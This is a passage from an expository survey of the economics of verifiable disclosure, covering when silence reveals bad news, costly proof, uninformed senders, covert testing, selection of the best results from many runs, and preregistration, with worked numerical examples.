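Shishkin and colleagues also revisit Milgrom's sales game and let the buyer order only whole units. The seller may be able to withhold information in this version too. So for a decision with a few fixed options, a law against lying may not be enough, and compulsory disclosure can make the buyer better off.

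### Senders who want different things

Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) extended the argument to several informed players, such as competing firms, who can disclose evidence before they play a game. They looked for conditions under which every equilibrium is fully revealing. The main condition is that each player always gains when the others' beliefs about it move in a particular direction.

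For example, suppose two competing firms each choose how much to produce, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. Firm B has no production costs. Firm A has a cost per unit of either 0 or 3, with equal probability, and can prove which. If B doesn't know A's cost, it produces 4.5 units. If it knows the cost is low, it produces only 4 because it expects more competition, and if it knows the cost is high, it produces 5.

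| Firm A's cost per unit | Profit if B can't tell | Profit if B knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4 |

A low-cost firm therefore proves its cost, and B takes silence to mean a high cost. If the firms sold competing products and chose prices instead, A would usually want to appear to have high costs, because B would then expect A to charge more and would raise its own price. Unravelling would start with the high-cost firm, and B would take silence as a sign of a low cost. The worst case therefore depends on how the firms compete.

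The worst-case types of Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet also cover senders who want to move beliefs in different directions. Suppose an employer wants someone moderately experienced. Novices and veterans would both like to pass for moderately experienced, but neither wants to pass for the other. Moderately experienced applicants want the employer to know the truth. The arrows between types run from each end towards the middle and never form a loop. If the employer treats anyone who hides their experience as a novice, moderately experienced applicants and veterans both do better by proving what they are. Treating anyone who hides it as a veteran would work just as well, so there is no longer a single natural way to interpret silence, but the employer can still choose a belief that discourages it.

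When there are no loops, full disclosure is an equilibrium, but Wu points out that it may not be the only one. According to Wu, it is the only one if the sender can prove any true statement and always prefers the receiver to do more of the same thing, and if the receiver benefits less from each additional step.

A sender may also have nothing to gain from revealing the truth. *From Design to Disclosure* studies a buyer, here the sender, who can prove how much she values a product before a monopolist sets the price. If she proves that the product is worth $400 to her, the monopolist charges $400 and she gains nothing by buying it.

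Suppose a buyer's value for a product is $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500 with equal probability, and the monopolist selling it has no costs. If she reveals nothing, his best price is $300, and she buys only if her value is at least that. She could instead reveal only whether her value is above $200. If it is, he charges $300. If it isn't, he earns the same on average by charging $100 or $200, so suppose he charges $100.

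| What the buyer reveals | Price | Buyer's average gain | Monopolist's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 | $60 | $180 |
| Whether her value is above $200 | $100 or $300 | $80 | $220 |
| Her exact value | Her exact value | $0 | $300 |

All three rows are equilibria. In the last one, the monopolist takes silence to mean that the buyer values the product at $500, which is the worst case for a buyer who wants a low price. The middle row is better than silence for both sides, because buyers with low values now get the product. The paper proves a much more general result for senders who never strictly gain from revealing everything. Suppose a designer could decide in advance what the monopolist would learn about the buyer. Under the paper's conditions, any pair of average payoffs the designer could produce can also arise, at least approximately, in an equilibrium with voluntary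 disclosure.

### When the informed side would rather be unable to speak

The buyer in the last row of that table would be better off if she had no way to prove her value. The monopolist would then charge $300, and she would gain $60 on average instead of nothing. As *From Design to Disclosure* notes, the option to disclose can leave the sender worse off than having no evidence. Health insurance raises a similar worry. If customers are allowed to show insurers their genetic test results, those with good results will do so, and the rest may have to show theirs too. In 2008 the US Congress banned health insurers from basing contracts on such results.

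In the five-grade example, unravelling doesn't change the seller's average earnings, which are $300 whether everyone discloses or nobody does. But if she dislikes risk, she would prefer a rule of silence that guaranteed her the $300. She would have to commit to it before learning her grade, because if she learned it was 5 she would want to prove it.

The losses can be much larger when the receiver is an opponent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker faces a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI adviser knows which, wants to help the defender, and can publicly prove what it knows. The attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack.

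| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Attacker gets if the defender is strong | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2. With the adviser, a strong defender's strength becomes public and the attacker stays away, which gives the defender 3. But the attacker also knows that silence means weakness and responds to it with a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, although the adviser is honest, well informed and on the defender's side.

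Mattsson and colleagues note that the adviser could restore the payoff of 2 by committing in advance to say nothing useful. Intending to stay silent wouldn't be enough, because if the defender turned out to be strong, the adviser would want to say so.

The result also depends on how common strong defenders are. If more than two-thirds of defenders were strong, the attacker would do best not to attack a silent one. A strong defender would then gain nothing by proving its strength, and silence could last without any commitment, as with the buyer who accepts or rejects.

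Sometimes a sender can't prove what it wants to without revealing something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which two countries are close to war over territory. The first country offers to divide the territory but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but it wouldn't guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. A strong second country may therefore refuse inspection. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little and they go to war.

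DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each player delegates its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can take the other players' devices into account. The device discloses its owner's information only to players who have submitted the agreed devices, which also fix what everyone will do with the information. It withholds the information from anyone else and punishes them. The second country could then prove its strength to an opponent already bound not to use what it learned about the weak point.

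DiGiovanni and Clifton show that such devices can support any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others punished it and withheld their information from it. However, the players must be able to inspect one another's devices and make binding commitments, which DiGiovanni and Clifton considered beyond the systems of the time.

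## When silence has an innocent explanation

In Milgrom's sales game, the buyer knows that the seller has evidence and could show it for free, so he can take her silence as a sign that the evidence is bad. Real sellers often have other reasons to say nothing. Proof can be expensive, and some sellers never ran the test. A buyer who can't rule out such reasons can't treat every silent seller as the worst one, so sellers with bad news can pass for sellers who have an innocent reason to stay silent.

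In most of the examples below, quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects. With no information, he pays 0.5.

### When proof costs money

Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) studied sellers who must pay to disclose. The cost might be a laboratory's fee, or it might be what accountants call a proprietary cost, the business a firm loses when rivals read what it publishes.

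If disclosure costs *c*, a seller with quality *x* ends up with *x* − *c* by disclosing. Only sellers above some threshold *T* will do so. The silent sellers then have qualities between 0 and *T*, which average *T*/2, and the buyer pays that for an item without proof. A seller exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

If *c* is 0.1, the lowest fifth of sellers stay silent and the buyer pays them 0.1. A seller with quality 0.19 would like the buyer to know it, but proving it would leave her with only 0.09. If *c* is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

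Silence is still bad news here, but it no longer means the worst case. Half of the silent sellers have items worth more than the buyer pays, and half have items worth less. To work out what to pay for an unproven item, the buyer needs to know how much proof costs. If he wrongly believed that it cost 0.3, he would pay 0.3, so a seller who doesn't intend to disclose has a reason to exaggerate the cost. The buyer can look up a laboratory's fee, but he may have to rely on the firm's own claim about a proprietary cost.

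He also needs to know how much he could have learned from the evidence. Suppose the test is crude and can only move his estimate to between 0.25 and 0.75, again with every value equally likely. At a cost of 0.1, the threshold is then 0.45, and 40% of sellers stay silent instead of 20%. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, credits a 1990 paper by Verrecchia with the general result that more precise information lowers the threshold. Other models predict the opposite, and Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, concedes that the link between assumptions and predictions here is fragile.

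Even a buyer who knows the cost of proof may not know which sellers will stay silent. In the five-grade example, suppose proof costs $120. If only sellers with grades 1 and 2 stay silent, silence earns $150, and a seller with grade 3 prefers to prove her grade and keep $180. But if sellers with grade 3 stay silent too, silence earns $200, so they prefer silence. Both outcomes are equilibria. Sellers with grades 1, 2 and 3 all do better in the second, and those with grades 4 and 5 do equally well in either. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that whenever there are two equilibria, sellers prefer the one with less disclosure. There is only one equilibrium if quality follows a log-concave distribution, such as the normal.

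Sellers as a group lose from costly proof. When *c* is 0.1, four-fifths of them pay it, so their average earnings fall from 0.5 to 0.42. The buyer pays what he expects the item to be worth either way. Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal, even when the information has more than private value, and that the government should subsidize sales without disclosure. In this example, a subsidy of 0.4 on unproven items would end all disclosure. He warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

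A firm may be right to say that disclosure would help its competitors, yet still be unable to keep the information secret. Suppose two firms with no production costs each choose how much to produce. The market price is a number minus their total output, and that number is equally likely to be 6 or 12. Only one firm knows which it is.

| Informed firm's policy | Revenue if demand is low | Revenue if demand is high | Average |
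|---|---|---|---|
| Never disclose | 2.25 | 20.25 | 11.25 |
| Always disclose | 4 | 16 | 10 |

The firm would do better on average if it could commit to silence. But suppose its manager cares about today's share price. Investors who don't know demand value the firm at 11.25, and proof of high demand raises that to 16, so he discloses it even though this costs the firm 4.25 in revenue. Investors can then infer from silence that demand is low. In a similar model, Verrecchia also finds that the firm discloses everything once it has the information, although it would have preferred to commit to disclosing nothing.

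Whether a proprietary cost is a plausible excuse for silence also depends on what the evidence shows. Proof of a firm's low production costs can make a rival produce less, as in the earlier example of two competing firms, so the firm doesn't protect itself by hiding it. Smith contrasts this with evidence of strong demand for a product that rivals also make, which a firm might hide because it encourages them to produce more.

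### When the seller may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would change the share price but not future earnings. Proprietary costs can't explain this. In his model, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, the manager might not have the information, and a manager without it can't prove they don't have it.

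Suppose a seller has evidence of her quality with probability *q*, whatever that quality is, and can show it for free. Sellers with evidence disclose if their quality is above a threshold *t*. The silent group then contains all the ignorant sellers, who make up 1 − *q* of the total and have an average quality of 1/2. It also contains the informed sellers below the threshold, who make up *qt* of the total and average *t*/2. The buyer pays the average of the whole group:

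[(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *qt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*].

A seller at the threshold gets *t* if she discloses, so this average must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0,

and the positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that a seller has evidence | Threshold, and price paid for silence | Share of all sellers who stay silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
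|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The presence of ignorant sellers raises the price that sellers hiding evidence get. When *q* is 0.5, the items of sellers who are hiding evidence are worth 0.21 on average but sell for 0.41. The ignorant sellers also get 0.41, although their items are worth 0.5 on average, so they would prove their ignorance if they could.

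Buyers should therefore be more skeptical of silence when the chance *q* that the evidence exists is higher, but the protection silence gives informed sellers shrinks slowly as *q* rises. A silent seller is innocent with probability √(1 − *q*), so even when only one seller in a hundred lacks evidence, one silent seller in ten is innocent and the worst 9% of informed sellers can still hide.

A skeptical buyer now assumes the pattern of hiding that gives silent sellers the lowest average value, rather than assuming that each silent seller is the worst possible one. When *q* is 0.5, silent sellers would be worth 0.43 on average if informed sellers hid everything below 0.2, and 0.425 if they hid everything below 0.6. Both averages are higher than the equilibrium value of 0.41. Smith credits Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer with showing in 2011 that the equilibrium always gives the lowest possible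 average.

To use any of this, the buyer needs to estimate *q* for the seller he faces, and her own account is of little help because "I have nothing to show you" is cheap talk. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, the US Attorney General, who testified to the Senate in 2007 about his dismissal of nine federal prosecutors. He said 64 times in a four-hour hearing that he could not recall. Senators from his own party found this hard to believe of a man known for his memory, but they had no way to check what he remembered.

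Hummel and colleagues show that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when only the sender knows whether she is informed. They also suggest that outsiders can tell whether she is informed if finding out requires a procedure that they can observe and that always gives an answer. If the procedure is sometimes inconclusive, watching her carry it out isn't enough, because even a seller whose test usually works can pass off a bad result as an inconclusive one.

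A buyer can sometimes estimate *q* from the kind of information involved. Smith thinks the model suits drug companies, because investors can't predict when their trials will produce results. He doubts that it suits earnings guidance, because a firm is unlikely to know nothing useful about its own earnings. When managers clearly have the information, as when they black out parts of contracts in filings to the US securities regulator, he thinks a disclosure cost is a more likely explanation for silence. If quality follows a normal distribution, the share of firms that disclose depends only on *q*, so high average quality in an industry doesn't explain silence. The buyer's task is harder when he doesn't know how much evidence there could be. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a hedge fund that can choose where its published trading record begins.

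Being able to hide bad results can also change what the sender chooses to do. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) compares a project that always yields 4 with one that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. An agent picks one and wants an observer, who can't see her choice, to expect a high yield. She will have evidence of the outcome with probability 0.4. If the observer expects the safe project, he takes silence to mean 4. She can then switch to the risky one, show a 6 and hide a 0, which raises his estimate to 4.4 on average. So choosing the safe project can't be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, she chooses the risky project, the observer expects this, and his estimate averages 3. She would be better off with no control over disclosure, because she would then choose the safe project and his estimate would be 4.

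### Choosing not to look

So far, whether the seller has evidence has been a matter of luck, but often she can choose whether to get it. Suppose she initially knows no more than the buyer and can test her product at a cost of 0.05, and he can't see whether she has done so. If he expects her not to test, he pays 0.5 when she is silent. She could then test in secret, show any result above 0.5 and withhold the rest, which would earn her an extra 0.125 on average. That is more than the test costs, so she tests. The buyer works this out and concludes that every silent seller has a result, which leads to unravelling.

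Now suppose the law requires any seller who tests to publish the result, so she can no longer withhold a bad one. Her results would average 0.5, which is what she gets without testing, so the test would only cost her 0.05. She doesn't test, and the buyer learns nothing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that sellers fail to test and disclose only when disclosure is mandatory.

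The argument holds only if the test is secret. If the buyer could see the seller testing, he would know that she had a result, and she would have to show it even without a law. Testing would again bring her 0.5 on average, minus the cost. The law must also require sellers to disclose results but not to test, and it must be possible to catch a seller who hides a result. Finally, the seller must have no use for the result herself, since a manufacturer that could fix the defects it found might test anyway.

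When testing costs money, whether silence is innocent can depend on what buyers expect. If the test costs 0.2 and disclosure is voluntary, there are two equilibria. In one, buyers expect no tests and pay a silent seller 0.5, so a secret test isn't worth the money. In the other, buyers expect tests and pay a silent seller nothing, so every seller has to test.

Under the disclosure law, the buyer can take silence to mean that the seller has not tested the item, provided he trusts the enforcement. He loses the information a test would have given him, but in this example that leaves him no worse off, because he pays only what he expects the item to be worth. Matthews and Postlewaite asked whether it is even desirable for consumers to know the quality when they buy. The lost information would matter more if a test could show that the item was dangerous. A duty to test as well as to disclose would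 then give the buyer that information, but someone would have to pay for the tests.

Sellers can also choose to learn only part of the truth. *Covert learning and disclosure* describes Matthews and Postlewaite's seller as choosing between a test that reveals everything and no test. Its own model lets the sender secretly design any test for free. Suppose 30% of products are good, and a regulator approves a product if it is at least 50% likely to be good. A developer who learned and disclosed the exact truth would win approval 30% of the time. She can do better with a test that all good products and three-sevenths of bad ones pass. Then 60% of products pass, half of those are good, and the regulator approves every product that passes.

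The paper's main result is that if the sender can prove news better than the prior, the receiver learns everything she discovered, and she influences him only by choosing what not to learn. In the example, she must be able to prove what a pass is worth, because a regulator who sees only the word "pass" needs to know how many bad products would also have passed.

The paper also finds that the receiver does best when the sender can prove only conclusive good news. The developer then gains nothing from a lenient test. She finds out whether her product is good and proves it when she can, and the regulator approves only good products. If she can't prove anything that would raise the regulator's belief above the prior, there is always an equilibrium in which she learns nothing and reports nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for her.

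DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a seller who must pay for information about her asset. They find that the test and the disclosure policy together make the asset's value when the seller stays silent as low as possible, much as in the version of Dye's model above. They expect pass/fail tests to dominate when sellers choose the information. A social planner could improve the outcome and save on testing costs by raising the standard for a pass. The published version, *Test Design*, gives the example of a PhD student who can submit a paper to a journal before looking for an academic job. If the journal invites her to revise it, she tells employers. If she says nothing, they can't tell whether the journal rejected the paper or she never sent it.

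### When hiding bad news is dangerous

In 2012, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of Avandia, its diabetes drug. Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into how it had handled cars that accelerated unintentionally. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) uses both cases to introduce a model in which the threat of such penalties changes what others can infer from a company's silence.

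Adding a penalty to the earlier cost example shows the basic effect. Proof of quality still costs 0.1, but items below 0.2 are now defective. A seller can admit a defect for free, but faces an expected fine of 0.35 if she hides it. There is an equilibrium in which every seller with a defective item admits it. The silent sellers then have qualities between 0.2 and 0.4, and the buyer pays them 0.3. Without the fine, the silent sellers were the worst fifth, and the buyer paid them 0.1.

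Sellers between 0.2 and 0.4 no longer need to pay for proof. Marinovic and Varas likewise find that litigation risk crowds out the disclosure of good news, because investors already infer some of it from silence. This saves disclosure costs, so a strict legal regime can be an efficient way to inform investors, especially when the information is proprietary.

Silence is good news only if the fine is large enough. If the fine were 0.15, sellers with items worth less than about 0.03 would hide them, since they have the most to gain from being mistaken for sellers of better items. Silent sellers would be paid about 0.18, and the silent group would combine the worst items with some decent ones. Before treating silence as good news, a reader therefore has to know both how large the fine is and how likely a hidden defect is to be discovered.

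Marinovic and Varas model a firm whose value moves between high and low over time. If investors were sure that the firm would announce bad news at once, its silence would raise the share price, and a firm with bad news would be tempted to stay silent too. So in equilibrium, once the share price has fallen to a certain level, a firm with bad news discloses it only with some probability, and the price stays at that level until it does. A firm with good news stays silent when investors undervalue it moderately and pays for disclosure only when they undervalue it severely.

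In an extension of the model, a whistle-blower can investigate the firm at a cost and earns a reward for exposing concealment. Some concealment always remains, however large the penalty, because the whistle-blower would have no reason to investigate if firms never hid anything.

### Fear of setting a precedent

A firm may also keep quiet about good news because disclosing it would make silence harder to excuse later. Suppose each firm's quality varies independently from year to year, half of firms collect figures on it every year, and the other half never do. A firm that publishes its figure this year proves that it collects them, so if it publishes nothing next year, buyers will assume the worst.

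A firm that stays silent this year keeps its excuse for staying silent next year. If firms think only about the current year, they behave as in the first row of the earlier table, and buyers put the chance that a silent firm collects figures at 29%. Its silence next year is then worth 0.46. If it does collect figures, it can disclose a good result next year and hide a bad one, so it expects to earn about 0.60, compared with 0.50 if it had disclosed this year. Disclosing now therefore reduces its expected earnings next year by about 0.10. Firms that thought ahead would treat this like any other disclosure cost, and some with above-average quality would stay silent. The exact numbers would change because buyers would then judge silent firms differently.

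Smith describes a 2008 model by Einhorn and Ziv that combines a disclosure cost with this kind of link between years. In their model, firms that disclose in one period are more likely to disclose in the next, so a firm's record helps a reader interpret its silence. If a firm has reported a figure for five years and then stops, it can hardly claim not to have it. A firm that has never reported the figure may not have it, or may have kept quiet to preserve that doubt. Smith also cites work by Beyer and Dye in which managers disclose bad news to build a reputation for being forthcoming.

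A sender may be silent because he is waiting for other news to come out. In a model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, a manager with mediocre news knows that public news about the firm is on its way. If the public news is good, he may never need to disclose his own, and if it is bad, disclosing his own may limit the damage. As Marinovic and Varas note, this makes disclosures cluster in bad times. A reader who knows that an announcement is due should make some allowance for silence before it, but less if the news is bad and the sender still says nothing.

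Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) consider a manager who may learn more than one piece of news. Before he discloses the first, he has to think about what he might later learn and want to disclose. In the 2014 version of their model, investors respond more favourably to the same disclosure if it comes later. If a manager discloses one item early and nothing else, investors think it more likely that he has hidden the other.

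## Showing the best results out of many

A seller often has more evidence than the buyer has time to read. An applicant with a dozen former employers sends two references, and an advertisement has room for only a few test results. Even a seller with excellent evidence has to leave most of it out, so the buyer can't treat every omission as a sign of bad news.

### The *K* best of *N*

Milgrom studied a variant of his sales game in which the seller has *N* observations about her product, but the buyer can take in only *K*. For a given quality, the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, which has the monotone likelihood ratio property, so a higher observation is always better news. By Proposition 7, the game has a sequential equilibrium in which the seller always reports the *K* most favourable observations.

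Suppose five laboratories gave a product scores of 90, 80, 60, 50 and 40, and the buyer will read two of them. In this equilibrium, the seller shows the 90 and the 80, and the buyer assumes that none of the other three is above 80. She can't do better with a different report:

- If she shows the 90 and the 60, he assumes that the other three are no higher than 60.
- If she shows the 90 and says that another score was "at least 70", he reads this as 70 and assumes that the rest are no higher than 70.
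- If she shows only the 90, he assumes that the other four are as low as a score can be.

Milgrom's proof works the same way for any scores. The buyer takes each reported score to be the lowest value consistent with the report. Raising one of those values improves a score he has seen and may also raise the upper limit he infers for the unreported scores. By Proposition 4, both changes increase the quality he expects. It doesn't matter which laboratory a score came from, so the seller does best to report the *K* highest scores exactly. The buyer is then correct to assume that no unreported score is higher than the reported ones.

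Proposition 7 doesn't rule out other equilibria. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which the sender also knows the quality itself and each result can take only a few values. This version has other equilibria, including some in which the sender shows fewer than *K* results. But showing the *K* best is the only equilibrium outcome if the receiver always responds more favourably to more favourable evidence.

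Farina and colleagues call this behaviour selection and distinguish it from concealment. A seller who shows the 90 and the 80 is selecting. The buyer can allow for this but can't deter it, because every seller has to leave out three scores. If the seller shows only the 90, he is concealing, because the buyer had room for another score. The buyer can deter concealment by assuming the worst about the missing second score.

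### One pass from five runs

Suppose a good product passes a test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4, and the buyer initially thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad. If the seller ran the test once and the product passed, the buyer puts the probability that it is good at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67.

Now suppose he knows that she ran it five times and picked one result to show him. She can show a pass unless all five runs failed, so the probability that the product is good is

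(1 − 0.2⁵) ÷ [(1 − 0.2⁵) + (1 − 0.6⁵)] = 0.9997 ÷ (0.9997 + 0.9222) = 0.52.

The buyer learns very little from the pass, because 92% of bad products also pass at least once in five runs. A naive buyer would still put the probability that the product is good at 0.67.

The skeptical buyer isn't fooled, but he has lost information. Suppose he accepts a product if it is more likely to be good than bad. After a single run, he makes the right decision 70% of the time. The table shows how often he is right if the seller runs the test five times and shows her best results.

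| Results shown out of five | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 83% |

Even the best two results out of five are slightly less useful to him than the result of a single run. Two passes picked from five runs raise his probability to only 0.60, compared with 0.80 for two passes from two runs. He learns much more if the seller shows one pass and one fail. He then concludes that the other three runs failed too, and his probability drops to 0.02.

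### Why more evidence can help at first

Each extra run of this test makes the buyer's decisions worse, but a few extra runs of a harder test can improve them. Suppose good products pass the harder test with probability 0.4 and bad ones with probability 0.1, and the seller again shows one result.

| Number of runs | Right decisions, easier test | Right decisions, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 65% |
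| 2 | 66% | 73% |
| 4 | 56% | 76% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |

When the seller runs the harder test once, a fail is weak evidence of a bad product because 60% of good products also fail. After four runs, only 13% of good products have no pass, so a seller without one probably has a bad product. But 34% of bad products now have at least one pass. That share grows with more runs, until nearly every seller has a pass.

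Extra results make it more damaging to have nothing good to show, which Farina and colleagues call the revelation effect. They also give sellers of bad products more chances to look good, which they call the imitation effect. They credit Fishman and Hagerty's *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (1990) with showing that extra evidence can either help or hurt when the sender reports one result with two possible values. Fishman and Hagerty also gave conditions under which the receiver eventually learns nothing from the report.

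Farina and colleagues extend this to any *K* and to results with more than two values. They measure informativeness by the correlation between the true quality and the receiver's response. This correlation rises with *K* if *N* is fixed, and with *N* if the sender shows everything. If *K* is fixed, the correlation may rise at first as *N* grows, but it eventually falls towards zero.

In their main example, quality is high or low with equal probability and each result is a grade from A to D. A high-quality item gets an A 45% of the time and a low-quality item 10% of the time. These are the model's predictions:

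| Results available | Informativeness if the sender shows one | Informativeness if the sender shows three |
|---|---|---|
| Only as many as she shows | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

With three results per item, only 9% of high-quality items have three As, so the receiver seldom sees such clear evidence. With ten, 90% of high-quality items have at least three As, compared with only 7% of low-quality items. With fifty, 89% of low-quality items also have at least three.

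### Measurements without a top grade

The imitation effect eventually dominates because a pass or an A is the best possible result, and any seller can get one if she tries often enough. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies measurements on a continuous scale, where a product's best result can still be higher if the product is better. Each reading is the true quality plus a random error, and the buyer sees the highest of *N* readings.

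A buyer who knows *N* can subtract the average amount by which picking the best inflates the reading. The accuracy of the corrected reading then depends on how much the best reading varies around that average. The next table compares three kinds of error, each with a standard deviation of 1 for a single reading.

| Distribution of the errors | Average inflation from picking the best of ten | Standard deviation of the best reading |
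|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| Gumbel | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 1.93 | 1.24 |

With normal errors, the best of ten readings is more accurate than one random reading, because very large errors are so rare that the highest readings bunch together. The average of all ten would be more accurate still, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Exponential errors have a longer upper tail, so the highest readings are more spread out. Errors that follow the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe extreme values, fall between these two cases. Picking the best reading shifts that distribution upwards without changing its shape, so a reader who allows for the shift learns as much from the best reading as from a random one.

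Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, for one reported reading, this pattern holds in a broad class of decision problems. Their conditions use F(*e*), the probability that an error is at most *e*. More selection always helps the buyer if log(−log F(*e*)) never curves upwards, and always harms him if it never curves downwards. They prove similar results for several reported readings under stricter conditions, which their main examples still meet.

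They also show that selection can't be harmful in every problem if the errors are symmetric. Showing the buyer a random reading is equivalent to taking two readings and tossing a coin to decide whether to show him the higher or the lower, without telling him which it is. Telling him could only help, so the higher reading and the lower one can't both be worse for him than a random one. But with symmetric errors, if one were worse in every problem, the other would be too.

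As *N* grows without limit, the buyer learns the quality exactly in some cases. If errors cannot exceed one point, the best of a huge number of readings is almost exactly one point too high. The buyer also learns the quality with normal errors, though slowly. With exponential errors, the standard deviation of the best reading levels off at about 1.28, so the reading never becomes worthless.

These results bear on whether examiners should let candidates choose which questions to answer. They also show that when the best of many readings is accurate enough, a reader who has to pay for each result may prefer to commit to a low *K*, accepting only a few. Di Tillio and colleagues find that if a sender is instead free to show everything she collected, unravelling returns and she in effect does so.

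### When the number of runs is secret

So far, the buyer has known *N*. Suppose instead that he sees one pass on the easier test and thinks the seller was equally likely to have run it once or five times, whatever the quality of her product. A seller with a good product then has a pass to show with probability 0.90, the average of 0.8 and 0.9997, and a seller with a bad product has one with probability 0.66. The buyer's probability that the product is good is therefore 0.58.

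After seeing a pass, the buyer puts the chance that the product is good at 0.58, because he doesn't know whether the seller ran the test once or five times. If he knew, he would put it at 0.67 for one run and 0.52 for five. Sellers who ran the test five times are more likely to have a pass to show, so the buyer should then put the chance of five runs at 62%. If he also suspected that sellers of bad products run more tests, he would trust the pass even less.

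In this example, chance determined the number of runs. If the seller chooses the number, the buyer may be able to work it out from her incentives. Suppose a good product is worth $100 to him and a bad one nothing, he pays what he expects the product to be worth, and each run costs the seller $22. If he expects exactly one run, he pays $67 for a pass and $25 for a fail, and he treats a missing result as a fail. One run brings the seller $50 on average, or $28 after the cost, which is more than the $25 she would get for showing nothing. If the run fails, a second would raise her expected price by only $21, less than it costs, so she stops. The buyer is therefore right to expect one run.

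As in the earlier example of a secret test, secrecy makes the seller test more and leaves her worse off. Herresthal (2022) reports in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that Henry found a similar effect in 2009. In Henry's model, a researcher does more research when the amount is hidden, to have more results to pick from. The decision-maker ends up better informed because unravelling lets him infer all the results. The researcher would prefer to be able to commit to disclosing everything.

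Herresthal's own model concerns a company and a regulator who would agree if they knew whether a product was safe. When they are unsure, the regulator insists on a higher probability of safety. Suppose that 60 of every 100 products are safe, and the regulator keeps a product on the market if it is at least 55% likely to be safe. A further test would give these results:

| Test result | Safe products | Dangerous products |
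|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | 30 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 30 | 30 |
| Proof of danger | 0 | 10 |

If the regulator can see the test, he withdraws the 70 products that lack proof of safety, 43% of which are safe. A company willing to sell anything at least 20% likely to be safe would rather keep those products on the market, so it doesn't test. If it can test in secret, it tests and reports only proof of danger. The regulator then leaves the other 90 products on the market, 67% of which are safe. Both sides prefer this to no testing, because it removes ten dangerous products.

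Secrecy instead makes the regulator worse off if the company's own standard is 45%. That company would run the test even in public, because it is willing to lose products that are only 43% likely to be safe. Secrecy then only lets it withhold the inconclusive results.

Herresthal also finds that partial secrecy can be best when the two sides disagree strongly. In this example, if the company has the 20% standard, the regulator could inspect its files in up to one case in nine without discouraging it from testing.

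### Making the number of runs verifiable

Preregistration addresses the problem of a secret *N*. Before each run, the seller enters it in a public register that she can't edit later. The buyer can then count the runs and check her claim that she has reported everything she knows. If he sees five entries but is shown only one pass, he assumes the other four runs failed and puts the probability of a good product at 0.02. A seller with three passes would therefore show all three, if the buyer is willing to read them.

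The register doesn't need to contain results, because the buyer's skepticism about missing results leads the seller to disclose them. Herresthal reports that Dahm, González and Porteiro found in 2009 that a compulsory register of medical trials combined with a voluntary database of results produces full transparency, but discourages research compared with the database alone. One reason, from Herresthal's own model, is that a company may decide not to look for a weak sign of danger if it can't hide one.

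A complete log kept automatically by the testing equipment could serve the same purpose after the fact. In both cases, the buyer must be confident that no runs took place off the record. The record must also specify in advance what counts as a pass. Otherwise a seller with one registered run can measure ten things and report the best result, and the buyer can no longer tell from the number of entries how many results the seller had to choose from.

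If the buyer can read only one result, knowing *N* lets him correctly lower his estimate from 0.67 to 0.52, but he still doesn't know how the other four runs turned out.

### Why a rule to show *K* results changes little

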